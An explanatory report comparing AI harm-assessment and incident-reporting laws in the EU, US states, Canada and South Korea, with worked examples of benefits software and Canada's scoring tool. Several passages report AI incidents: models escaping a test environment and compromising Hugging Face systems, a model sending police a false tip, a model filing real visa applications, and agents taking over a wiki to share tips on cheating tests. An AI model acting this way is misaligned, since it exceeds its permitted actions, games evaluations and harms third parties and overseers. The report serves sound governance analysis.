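# Harm assessments and incident reporting as tools of AI governance

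## The two duties and the laws that impose them

Governments use harm assessments and incident reports to find out what AI systems do to people. A harm assessment is a documented study, done before or during a system's use, of whom the system could harm, how badly, and how likely the harm is. An incident report is a notice to an authority that something has already gone wrong. Canada has required its federal agencies to do assessments since 2019. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have since passed laws, most of which require both assessments and incident reports. The laws differ a good deal in whom they cover, and several were not yet in effect in December 2026.

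For example, a public agency that pays housing benefit might buy software that scores claims for likely error and suspends payment on high-scoring claims until a caseworker has looked at the file. Before launch, the agency has to work out which claimants will tend to get high scores, how often the software was wrong on last year's claims, how long a family can go without the money while the file waits in a queue, and whom the family can ring. The agency writes down its answers and what it will do about them, such as limiting any suspension to five working days. That document is a harm assessment, specifically an impact assessment, because the system makes decisions about people.

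Suppose the agency discovers six months after launch that the software has suspended several hundred people who were entitled to every payment. They work irregular hours, and the software wrongly flagged their uneven income as fraud. If the law makes this a reportable event, someone has to tell an authority what happened and how they are responding.

A harm assessment is a forecast, so it can cover only harms that somebody thought of. An incident report rests on facts, but it comes after the harm, when claimants, for example, have already missed their rent. The EU's AI Act links the two duties. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a company that reports a serious incident must then investigate it, and the investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action.

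Both duties predate AI regulation. Harm assessment descends from environmental impact assessment, which the United States introduced with the National Environmental Policy Act, signed in January 1970. The act required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects before going ahead. European data protection law later adopted the same idea for projects that handle personal data. Incident reporting comes from medicine and aviation. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, so that doctors could report suspected side effects of drugs. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers.

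### Providers, deployers and developers

A law that imposes either duty has to specify who bears it, and the EU AI Act starts by distinguishing providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for payment or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. In the housing example, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer, though an agency that wrote the software itself would be both.

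Under the Act, the deployer, if it is a public body, has to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. The provider has to report serious incidents, which the Act defines as events that lead to any of the harms it lists. The main duty to report therefore falls on a company that may never have dealt with a claimant, unlike the public body that writes the assessment.

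Neither duty covers every AI system. Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems, and a system can fall into that category in two ways. The first is to be a product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, where EU law already requires an outside check of that product. The second is to have a use that Annex III lists as sensitive. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples, and names applications for public benefits among the reasons for having rules. A system on the Annex III list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, but the provider has to document that judgement before launch.

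The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. The Act classes the most capable of these as models with systemic risk, meaning that their reach or abilities could cause harm across the EU market. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

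American state laws cover a narrower group. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

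Every frontier developer in California has to report what the statute calls "critical safety incidents", but only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, have to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and summarise the results when they release a model. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model but little revenue would therefore have to report incidents but not assess catastrophic risk. The housing agency would have neither duty, even if its software ran on a frontier model, because the statute places these duties on developers alone.

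### Six regimes compared

The table shows the state of the law on 6 December 2026. "Both" means that a law imposes an assessment duty and a reporting duty, though not always on the same organisations.

| Regime | Who must comply | Which duty | In force on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models | Both | In part. Yes for general-purpose models, since 2 August 2025. Assessment duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
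| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Both; assessment for large developers only | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York, with extra duties for large ones | Both | No. Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Both | No. Starts on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties follow on 1 January 2028 |
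| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments that automate decisions about people, wholly or in part | Assessment | Yes, since 2019 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or offer it in products and services, with extra duties for "high-impact" systems and the largest models | Mainly assessment; no general duty to report each incident | Yes, since 22 January 2026, with a grace period on fines |

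Canada's directive is the clearest case of assessment without reporting. A federal department must complete an impact assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production and must monitor the results afterwards, but it does not have to notify an authority each time the system harms someone. South Korea comes closer to requiring both. Developers of the largest models must assess risks across a model's life, run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. For high-impact systems, roughly the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk ones, the law only calls for companies to make an effort to assess the effect on people's rights.

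The three American laws share a template. New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed and replaced it (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so descriptions from 2025 are unreliable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and developers must publish risk documents and report incidents from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The state adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds but exempted academic institutions, and the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law also gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI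 Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which imposes both duties. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* lists catastrophic-risk assessment and incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law's new requirement is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond California and New York.

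According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law's framework and audit duties for large developers take effect on 1 January 2028, and the rest of the law takes effect a year earlier. Wilson Sonsini (2026) also gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for most provisions. Incident reporting is neither a framework duty nor an audit duty, so it probably starts in 2027. If so, large developers would have to report incidents to Illinois for a year before the state requires them to have a framework.

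Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine sees "a de facto national compliance standard", arguing that developers of advanced models will operate in all three states anyway. Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. The first view is more accurate about who must comply, at least for California and New York, which use the same thresholds. But supervision is becoming a patchwork, since a company may soon face an emergency office in one state, a financial regulator in another and private auditors in the third.

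No federal law imposes the same duties. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer from September, concludes that developers have no broad nationwide duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older rules on securities, data breaches and particular industries cover some events, usually because of the damage done, whether or not AI was involved.

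### How the EU moved its dates

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. Under the original timetable, the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027. Many web pages still give these outdated dates.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Annex III rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I rules by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the main deadline. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including ones on serious incidents, into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

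The official reason was that companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards that did not exist yet, and many member states were late in setting up supervisory authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

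The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out most of what their providers and deployers must do. Those sections include the agency's rights assessment. The chapter on general-purpose models is not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2025. A prominent case under that chapter arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

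It is less clear whether anyone must already report a serious incident involving a high-risk system. The reporting rule, Article 73, is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, so read literally, the rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, accepts that date for Annex I products. On that reading, the amendment brought the reporting duty forward by a year for those products, although it was meant to give companies more time, because it replaced the clause that had delayed the rules for them until August 2027.

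There are two problems with this. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. In December 2026, this exemption covers every high-risk system on sale. The more natural conclusion is that Article 73 applies but binds nobody for now. That is still an odd result for a safety rule, and a cautious provider might well report anyway.

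According to the preamble, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model, Article 111's exemption for older systems lets it keep selling more units as long as the design stays the same. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The housing agency's deadline therefore depends on its launch date. If its software goes live in December 2026 and the design does not change much, the agency has until August 2030 to meet the Act's requirements, including the rights assessment. If it waits until January 2028, it has to do the assessment before the software processes its first claim. In the meantime, the agency still has to do an assessment under EU data protection law, which has required one for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018. The amended Article 27, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's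 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), will let the agency reuse the relevant parts of that assessment when the newer duty applies.

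## What the duties are meant to achieve, and whether the argument holds

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists four aims for the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Reports should warn authorities early about harmful patterns, make providers answer for their products, let authorities order corrections in time, and build public trust. Early warning and timely correction are one aim, since a warning is only useful if somebody acts on it. Researchers add two more. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats learning as a main purpose, with companies using past incidents to prevent new ones. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that real incidents can resolve disputes about how risky AI is, which gives lawmakers evidence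 for later rules.

The housing agency's wrongful suspensions show how these aims differ. Early warning means an authority hears about the first few hundred affected families and tells other cities using the same software to stop suspending claims. Learning means rival software companies check how their own products treat uneven income. Accountability means the provider pays a fine or the families get compensation. Lawmakers might use the case to decide whether software should be allowed to suspend payments at all, and claimants might trust the system more if they could see that somebody was checking it.

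Harm assessments are mainly meant to prevent harm, though they share some of the aims of incident reporting. Reporting comes too late to prevent the original incident, but it limits further harm, exposes weak controls and informs corrections, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

The case for making reports compulsory rests mostly on a gap in knowledge. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that AI companies understand the technology and its risks much better than governments do, and that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events. Their argument has four premises:

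1. Companies know things about harm from AI that governments do not.
2. Companies will not reliably share what they know unless they have to.
3. A legal duty will produce the information.
4. Somebody will act on it.

### Do companies know more than governments?

The premise looks strongest for models that the public cannot use yet. As Arnold and Llerena point out, frontier developers will probably be the first to use their own models. They may also run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Governments struggle to track even the systems already in use. A British report, covered in ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*, warned that the UK's technology department lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents and risked learning about new kinds of harm from the news.

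The best objection is that companies often do not know either. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing, and Anthropic did not detect this until late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people may have been the companies' own engineers, so the figure is better evidence of gaps in automated monitoring than of companies not knowing about incidents. But Sidhu and colleagues also argue that companies may be unable to detect some harms at all, especially when the effects are spread thinly over many people.

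Still, people who notice a problem usually tell a company before they tell a government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. Companies also hold the records that explain what went wrong. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, but OpenAI could describe the test its models were taking and the safeguards its researchers had switched off.

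Companies are better placed to find the cause of a harm than to notice the harm. For example, a family knows that its rent money has stopped long before the software company does, but only the company can work out that its model flags irregular wages as fraud. A reporting duty on companies will therefore miss some harms unless the people affected can report them too.

### Do companies share it anyway?

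In 2026, companies disclosed several incidents that US law probably did not require them to disclose. OpenAI described its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic published reports on cybersecurity incidents on 30 July and 9 September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described four more kinds of behaviour, which the company considered much less severe. In one case, Hoefer reports, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

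Since March 2025, six companies have also had a standing agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the first year of sharing with concrete safety improvements, but gives no figures or examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear.

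Other events in 2026 are less encouraging. Earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki and posted tips on how to cheat in the company's tests. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behavior* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that OpenAI officials knew for weeks and kept it quiet. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Representative Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face breach, whether it knew of similar cases.

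The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI may have sent it only after the press had the story, so the confirmation does not show that a legal duty worked where a request from members of Congress had failed.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September it published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This was a real improvement, but it came twelve days after the Reuters story. The July disclosure also came under some pressure, because Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier. Anthropic's October report is better evidence that a company will volunteer bad news, though it omits some details and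 the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request.

A purely voluntary system is also unfair to companies that disclose. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, whereas a general duty would spread that scrutiny across the industry.

Incident reporting has had mixed results in other industries. NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation has collected more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim. NASA also ran a similar scheme for the railway regulator, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would take part as willingly as airlines have, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share even technical details of their models. This evidence suggests that companies will disclose some incidents but can't be relied on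 to disclose embarrassing ones.

### Does a duty produce the information?

Reporting duties have produced reports in other fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires them to. They also cite a 2023 study by Kesari that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. This second result concerns behaviour rather than information, as companies may have improved their security to have less to report.

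The wording of a duty affects what companies disclose. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Vague wording causes similar problems. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the issues the regulator had identified.

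Some critics worry that a reporting duty could reduce the flow of information. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school warns in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that companies may hide vulnerabilities if they expect a report to bring automatic punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less with each other if telling another company about a problem triggers a duty to tell the regulator. It adds that if the definition of a reportable event is too broad, important reports will get lost among trivial ones.

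The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an obvious interest in narrow duties, but the objections are still reasonable. The Commission accepts part of the second objection. Its draft guidance limits the EU duty to serious incidents, partly to keep authorities from receiving reports that need no action.

But these are objections to particular designs. European aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with lenient treatment of people who report honest mistakes, and it requires authorities to remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites it as proof that a law can require reports without punishing the people who make them. How well this would work for frontier AI is uncertain. With the pilot's name removed, an aviation report could be about any of thousands of pilots, but so few companies build frontier models that readers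 could often guess which one had filed a report.

### The incentive not to look

A harder problem arises when a duty depends on what the company itself has found. Suppose two companies sell the same kind of benefits software. One checks a hundred suspended claims every month, finds that many were wrongly suspended, and has to report them. The other checks nothing, so it has nothing to report and looks safe, while the more careful company has to deal with the regulator and the press.

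Arnold and Llerena describe this incentive in risk assessments. If a company has to report only what its own assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company gains by doing a superficial one or skipping it. Deadlines can have the same flaw. The EU AI Act normally gives providers up to 15 days from becoming aware of a serious incident to report it. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic told the police department in early October, soon after detecting the tip, so such a deadline would not have covered most of the delay. Slow detection can be innocent, but a deadline that runs only from awareness gives companies no reason to detect incidents sooner.

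A reporting trigger can also require too much knowledge to apply. Under the American state laws, some events count only if they demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that often nobody can tell whether an event meets such a test without the information the report is meant to provide.

The remedy is to make monitoring compulsory. A law can set minimum standards for monitoring and assessment and require regular reports whether or not anything has gone wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, favours regular reports partly because they remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. The need to compel monitoring is also the best reason for having both duties. If the housing agency's impact assessment commits it to checking a sample of suspended claims each month, neither the agency nor its software supplier can easily remain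 unaware of the errors. An assessment duty without minimum standards would not have this effect.

### Does anyone act on the reports?

A report that nobody uses takes up company time and public money without helping anyone. Arnold and Llerena fear that reports will go unused if they stay inside a state agency with limited authority. They argue that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and that some restrict what the state may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of models. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that requiring reports does not create the capacity to respond to them. Wei and Heim note that an agency may also avoid asking for reports that could make it look as though it had failed at its job.

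One reply is that other bodies can act on a report besides the agency that receives it. Hoefer expects incident records to help evaluators decide what to test for, standards bodies see which precautions work, and insurers judge which controls reduce risk. But these groups can use the records only if they see them, or at least a summary. Arnold and Llerena observe that outside experts helped a great deal in analyzing the Hugging Face breach, which was possible only because the companies had made the basic facts public.

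Another reply is that a duty may change companies' behaviour before anyone reads a report, as Kesari's finding on identity theft suggests. But this effect would probably weaken if companies learned that reports had no consequences.

For AI, this premise has the least evidence behind it. Hoefer reports that the White House did not put an official in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to the federal government until October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face breach. The argument for the duties is sound up to its last step, which depends on agencies whose staff and powers vary widely.

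### Where the aims conflict

Learning from incidents depends on candour, while accountability depends on evidence that an authority or a court can use, often against the organisation that supplied it. Suppose the benefits software company writes in its report that its engineers noticed the problem with irregular wages in March and released the product anyway. Every other company in the business would benefit from that admission, but a lawyer for the families could use it against the company, so the company's own lawyers would want to delete it. Hoefer likewise argues that a frontier developer's frank account of what failed, and when its engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

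Wei and Heim conclude from other industries that systems rarely serve both aims, because the aims usually call for opposite designs. They suggest building a separate system for each. In American aviation, airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Confidential reports go to NASA instead, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar separation for AI investigations, in which an independent body would look for root causes and recommend improvements.

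The Commission, by contrast, expects one duty to serve all its aims, and the reports go to authorities that can also take action against the provider. This arrangement will probably serve accountability better than learning. Some measures could reduce the conflict between the two. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, although the facts in it could still help someone sue. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protection from liability, or credit with regulators, for companies that disclose near misses.

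The aims also conflict in smaller ways. Reports must arrive quickly to give early warning, but finding the cause of an incident, which is necessary for learning from it, can take months. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis will produce unreliable reports. The EU AI Act deals with this by allowing an incomplete first report. Building public trust requires publication, but Anthropic withheld details in October partly because they could have exposed weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

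| Aim | Design feature it needs |
|---|---|
| Early warning | A trigger that a company can recognise before it has finished investigating, and a short deadline that allows an incomplete first report |
| Learning across an industry | Reports of near misses, protection for those who report, and a body without power to punish that passes on the lessons |
| Accountability | A clear threshold, minimum standards for monitoring, and a named company answerable to an authority that can investigate and penalise |
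| Evidence for later rules | Common definitions and forms, so that officials can compare and count incidents |
| Public trust | Published summaries, with sensitive details removed |

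## Impact assessments for systems that make decisions about people

Laws differ on who must write an impact assessment and how much it must contain, but the steps follow much the same order everywhere. Canada's version is the easiest to follow because Canada publishes both its questions and its scoring rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire for federal departments.

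### From scope to update

The housing agency would start by describing the decision and what the software contributes to it. A score that only reorders a caseworker's queue does less damage than one that stops a payment. The housing software stops payments, so the agency has to assess the suspension, even though a caseworker opens the file a few days later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly includes any system that makes or supports a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment just by keeping a person in the process.

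Next, the agency works out how many people the software will affect and who they are, because the harm may fall mostly on a small group. The Canadian form, as worded in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), includes questions on what share of clients the system will cover, which clients will suffer the worst effects, and whether any variable could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Irregular income, for example, could be a proxy for disability if disabled people in the city do more casual work than others.

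The agency then lists what could go wrong for each group. The Canadian form sorts effects under five headings: rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and the environment. A family whose payments are wrongly suspended could fall behind on rent, go without medicine and live with an accusation of fraud. Missed overpayments count too, because the family may face a large debt a year later.

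Severity depends on how bad the harm is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. An eviction, for example, is much harder to undo than a late payment. To estimate likelihood, the agency needs test results. Suppose it runs the software on 40,000 of last year's claims, of which 38,000 were correct. The software flags 2,000 claims, including 500 correct ones, so a claimant with a correct claim has a 1.3% chance of a wrongful suspension. That risk may be much higher for some groups. If 2,000 of the correct claims came from people with irregular wages, and 400 of the 500 wrong flags fell on them, their chance is 20%, against less than 0.3% for everyone else.

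The Canadian form is weak here because none of the risk questions in its 2025 wording covers how often the system is wrong. The questions grade severity, duration and reversibility, and departments must say whether they compared the system's performance across groups, but a department could finish the scoring without working out a figure like the 20% above.

The agency can use the estimate to compare safeguards. Exempting people with irregular wages from automatic suspension would remove 400 of the 500 wrong flags. Limiting suspensions to five working days would leave the number of wrongful suspensions the same but make each one less harmful. The agency could do both, and it should name the person responsible for each.

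Someone with the authority to reject the system then has to decide whether to launch it, change it or drop it. An agency that has already bought the software and trained its staff will find it hard to drop the system, so the timing of the assessment matters. Canadian departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system they built. The form also has questions about non-automated alternatives and the consequences of not deploying the system at all.

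Departments must publish the final version in English and French on the government's open data portal. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle large volumes or operate in changing conditions. If the housing agency discovered several hundred wrongful suspensions, that would be reason enough to redo the estimate, regardless of the schedule.

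### How it differs from neighbouring checks

Three other studies often go by similar names. A data protection impact assessment starts from the data and covers why the agency needs wage records, who can see them and what risks the processing creates for people's rights. It overlaps heavily with an impact assessment and, if done carefully, could well catch the problem with irregular wages. But an agency could collect the right records lawfully, store them securely and still misread them, and a privacy officer focused on collection and storage might not notice.

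A bias audit is a narrower, statistical comparison of how a system treats different groups. In New York City's version, which covers hiring software, an auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. An audit by sex and ethnicity could find nothing wrong with the housing software while it suspended a fifth of correct claimants with irregular wages, because the audit does not compare claimants by how regular their wages are.

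Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must do a conformity assessment before selling it, to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. But the provider cannot know how long files wait in one city's queue or whether anyone there answers the phone. These facts determine how much harm a wrong flag does, so they belong in the deployer's impact assessment.

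### How Canada scores a system

The current Canadian questionnaire has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Share of maximum | Points, roughly | Main requirements |
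|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | 0–42 | A published general explanation of the system |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | 43–84 | Review by at least one expert; notice to clients; individual reasons for any refusal |
| III, high | 51–75% | 85–126 | As Level II, plus a human makes the final decision, staff take training courses, and the department's top official approves the system |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | 127–169 | As Level III, but with at least two experts and two independent reports, recurring training, and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

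The review requirements in the table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the other requirements come from the April 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. An earlier draft of the amendments, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the four levels but added some duties at Level I, including notice to clients and some staff training.

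Suppose the housing agency were a Canadian federal department and its software had a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, the software would get no deduction and stay at Level III, but with 62 its score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. One mitigation point can make the same difference for raw scores between about 85 and 99.

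At Level III, a caseworker would probably have to approve each suspension of a claimant's payments before it took effect, because a human must make the final decision. At Level II, the software could suspend payments by itself.

One argument for the deduction is that it rewards departments for planning safeguards early, and a department with 62 points has planned many. But the points are interchangeable. A department can earn them for privacy measures and record-keeping, and the deduction may then exempt it from having a person check each decision, even though good records do little to help a family whose payment has stopped.

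The deduction counts only safeguards that the department declares on the form. Safeguards required at the resulting impact level do not lower that level, which can change only if the department completes a new assessment.

Another flaw in the instructions is that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no points. But on risk questions, a department that doesn't know how its system affects people gets a lower risk score than one that found out and answered truthfully. The newer wording improves on this for a few questions about training data by offering "unsure" as an option and requiring the department to explain why.

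### An assessment of employment insurance software

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a published assessment of software similar to the housing agency's. Officers have to recalculate a person's unemployment benefit when new information about the claim arrives. The department has received about 300,000 of these cases each year since 2013, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. It trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change so that officers could work on the rest.

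The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The maximums were probably 126 and 46, as in an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. If so, the raw score was 24% of its maximum and the mitigation score was 63%. That mitigation score was too low for a deduction, which is consistent with the published current score of 30. This put the system in Level I, with no expert review and no notice to claimants, though three more points would have put it in Level II.

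Most of the 30 points came from questions that have little to do with harm. The questions about data contributed 18, including four for drawing on several data sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. The five questions about effects on people and the environment contributed one point each, because the department answered "little to no impact" to all of them. It also answered that the clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high, though these clients have claimed unemployment benefit.

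The low rating has some justification. The model dealt with terminated or dormant claims, so few of the people involved were waiting for their next payment. Officers would also check a random sample of the closed cases and recalculate any claim a client asked about.

But the written reasons are poor. The form requires the department to explain why it expects little effect on people's rights, and the department answered with a paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. It used the same paragraph, word for word, to answer six questions, including those on equality and dignity and on how long any effects would last. It consulted nobody outside the federal government.

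The most informative answer is on economic effects. The department said the model was 90% accurate in spotting unchanged claims, and that the worst case would be the model marking a claim as unchanged when the claimant was owed more money. The 90% figure could mean that the model correctly recognised 90% of the cases with no change, which would not show how many underpaid people it missed. It could also mean that 90% of the cases it marked as unchanged really were unchanged, in which case closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 errors, some of them underpayments. Claimants who never learned they were underpaid would have no reason to ask about it.

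An expert reviewer would probably have asked which meaning was right. Under the Secretariat's guide, reviewers should first check the department's answers against the evidence and confirm the impact level. Level I systems do not get this check, so the systems that a department has rated too low are the least likely to have their ratings corrected. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns more generally that scores from such tools can create risks when people misread them or lack guidance on how to use them.

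The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official in each department approve a summary of how a system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat seems to have wanted firmer evidence that departments were complying.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's version, the fundamental rights impact assessment, does not produce a score. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to do one if they deploy a high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers must also do one if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that sorts CVs with high-risk software does not have to, unless it provides a public service.

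The deployer must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, but it must update anything that is out of date.

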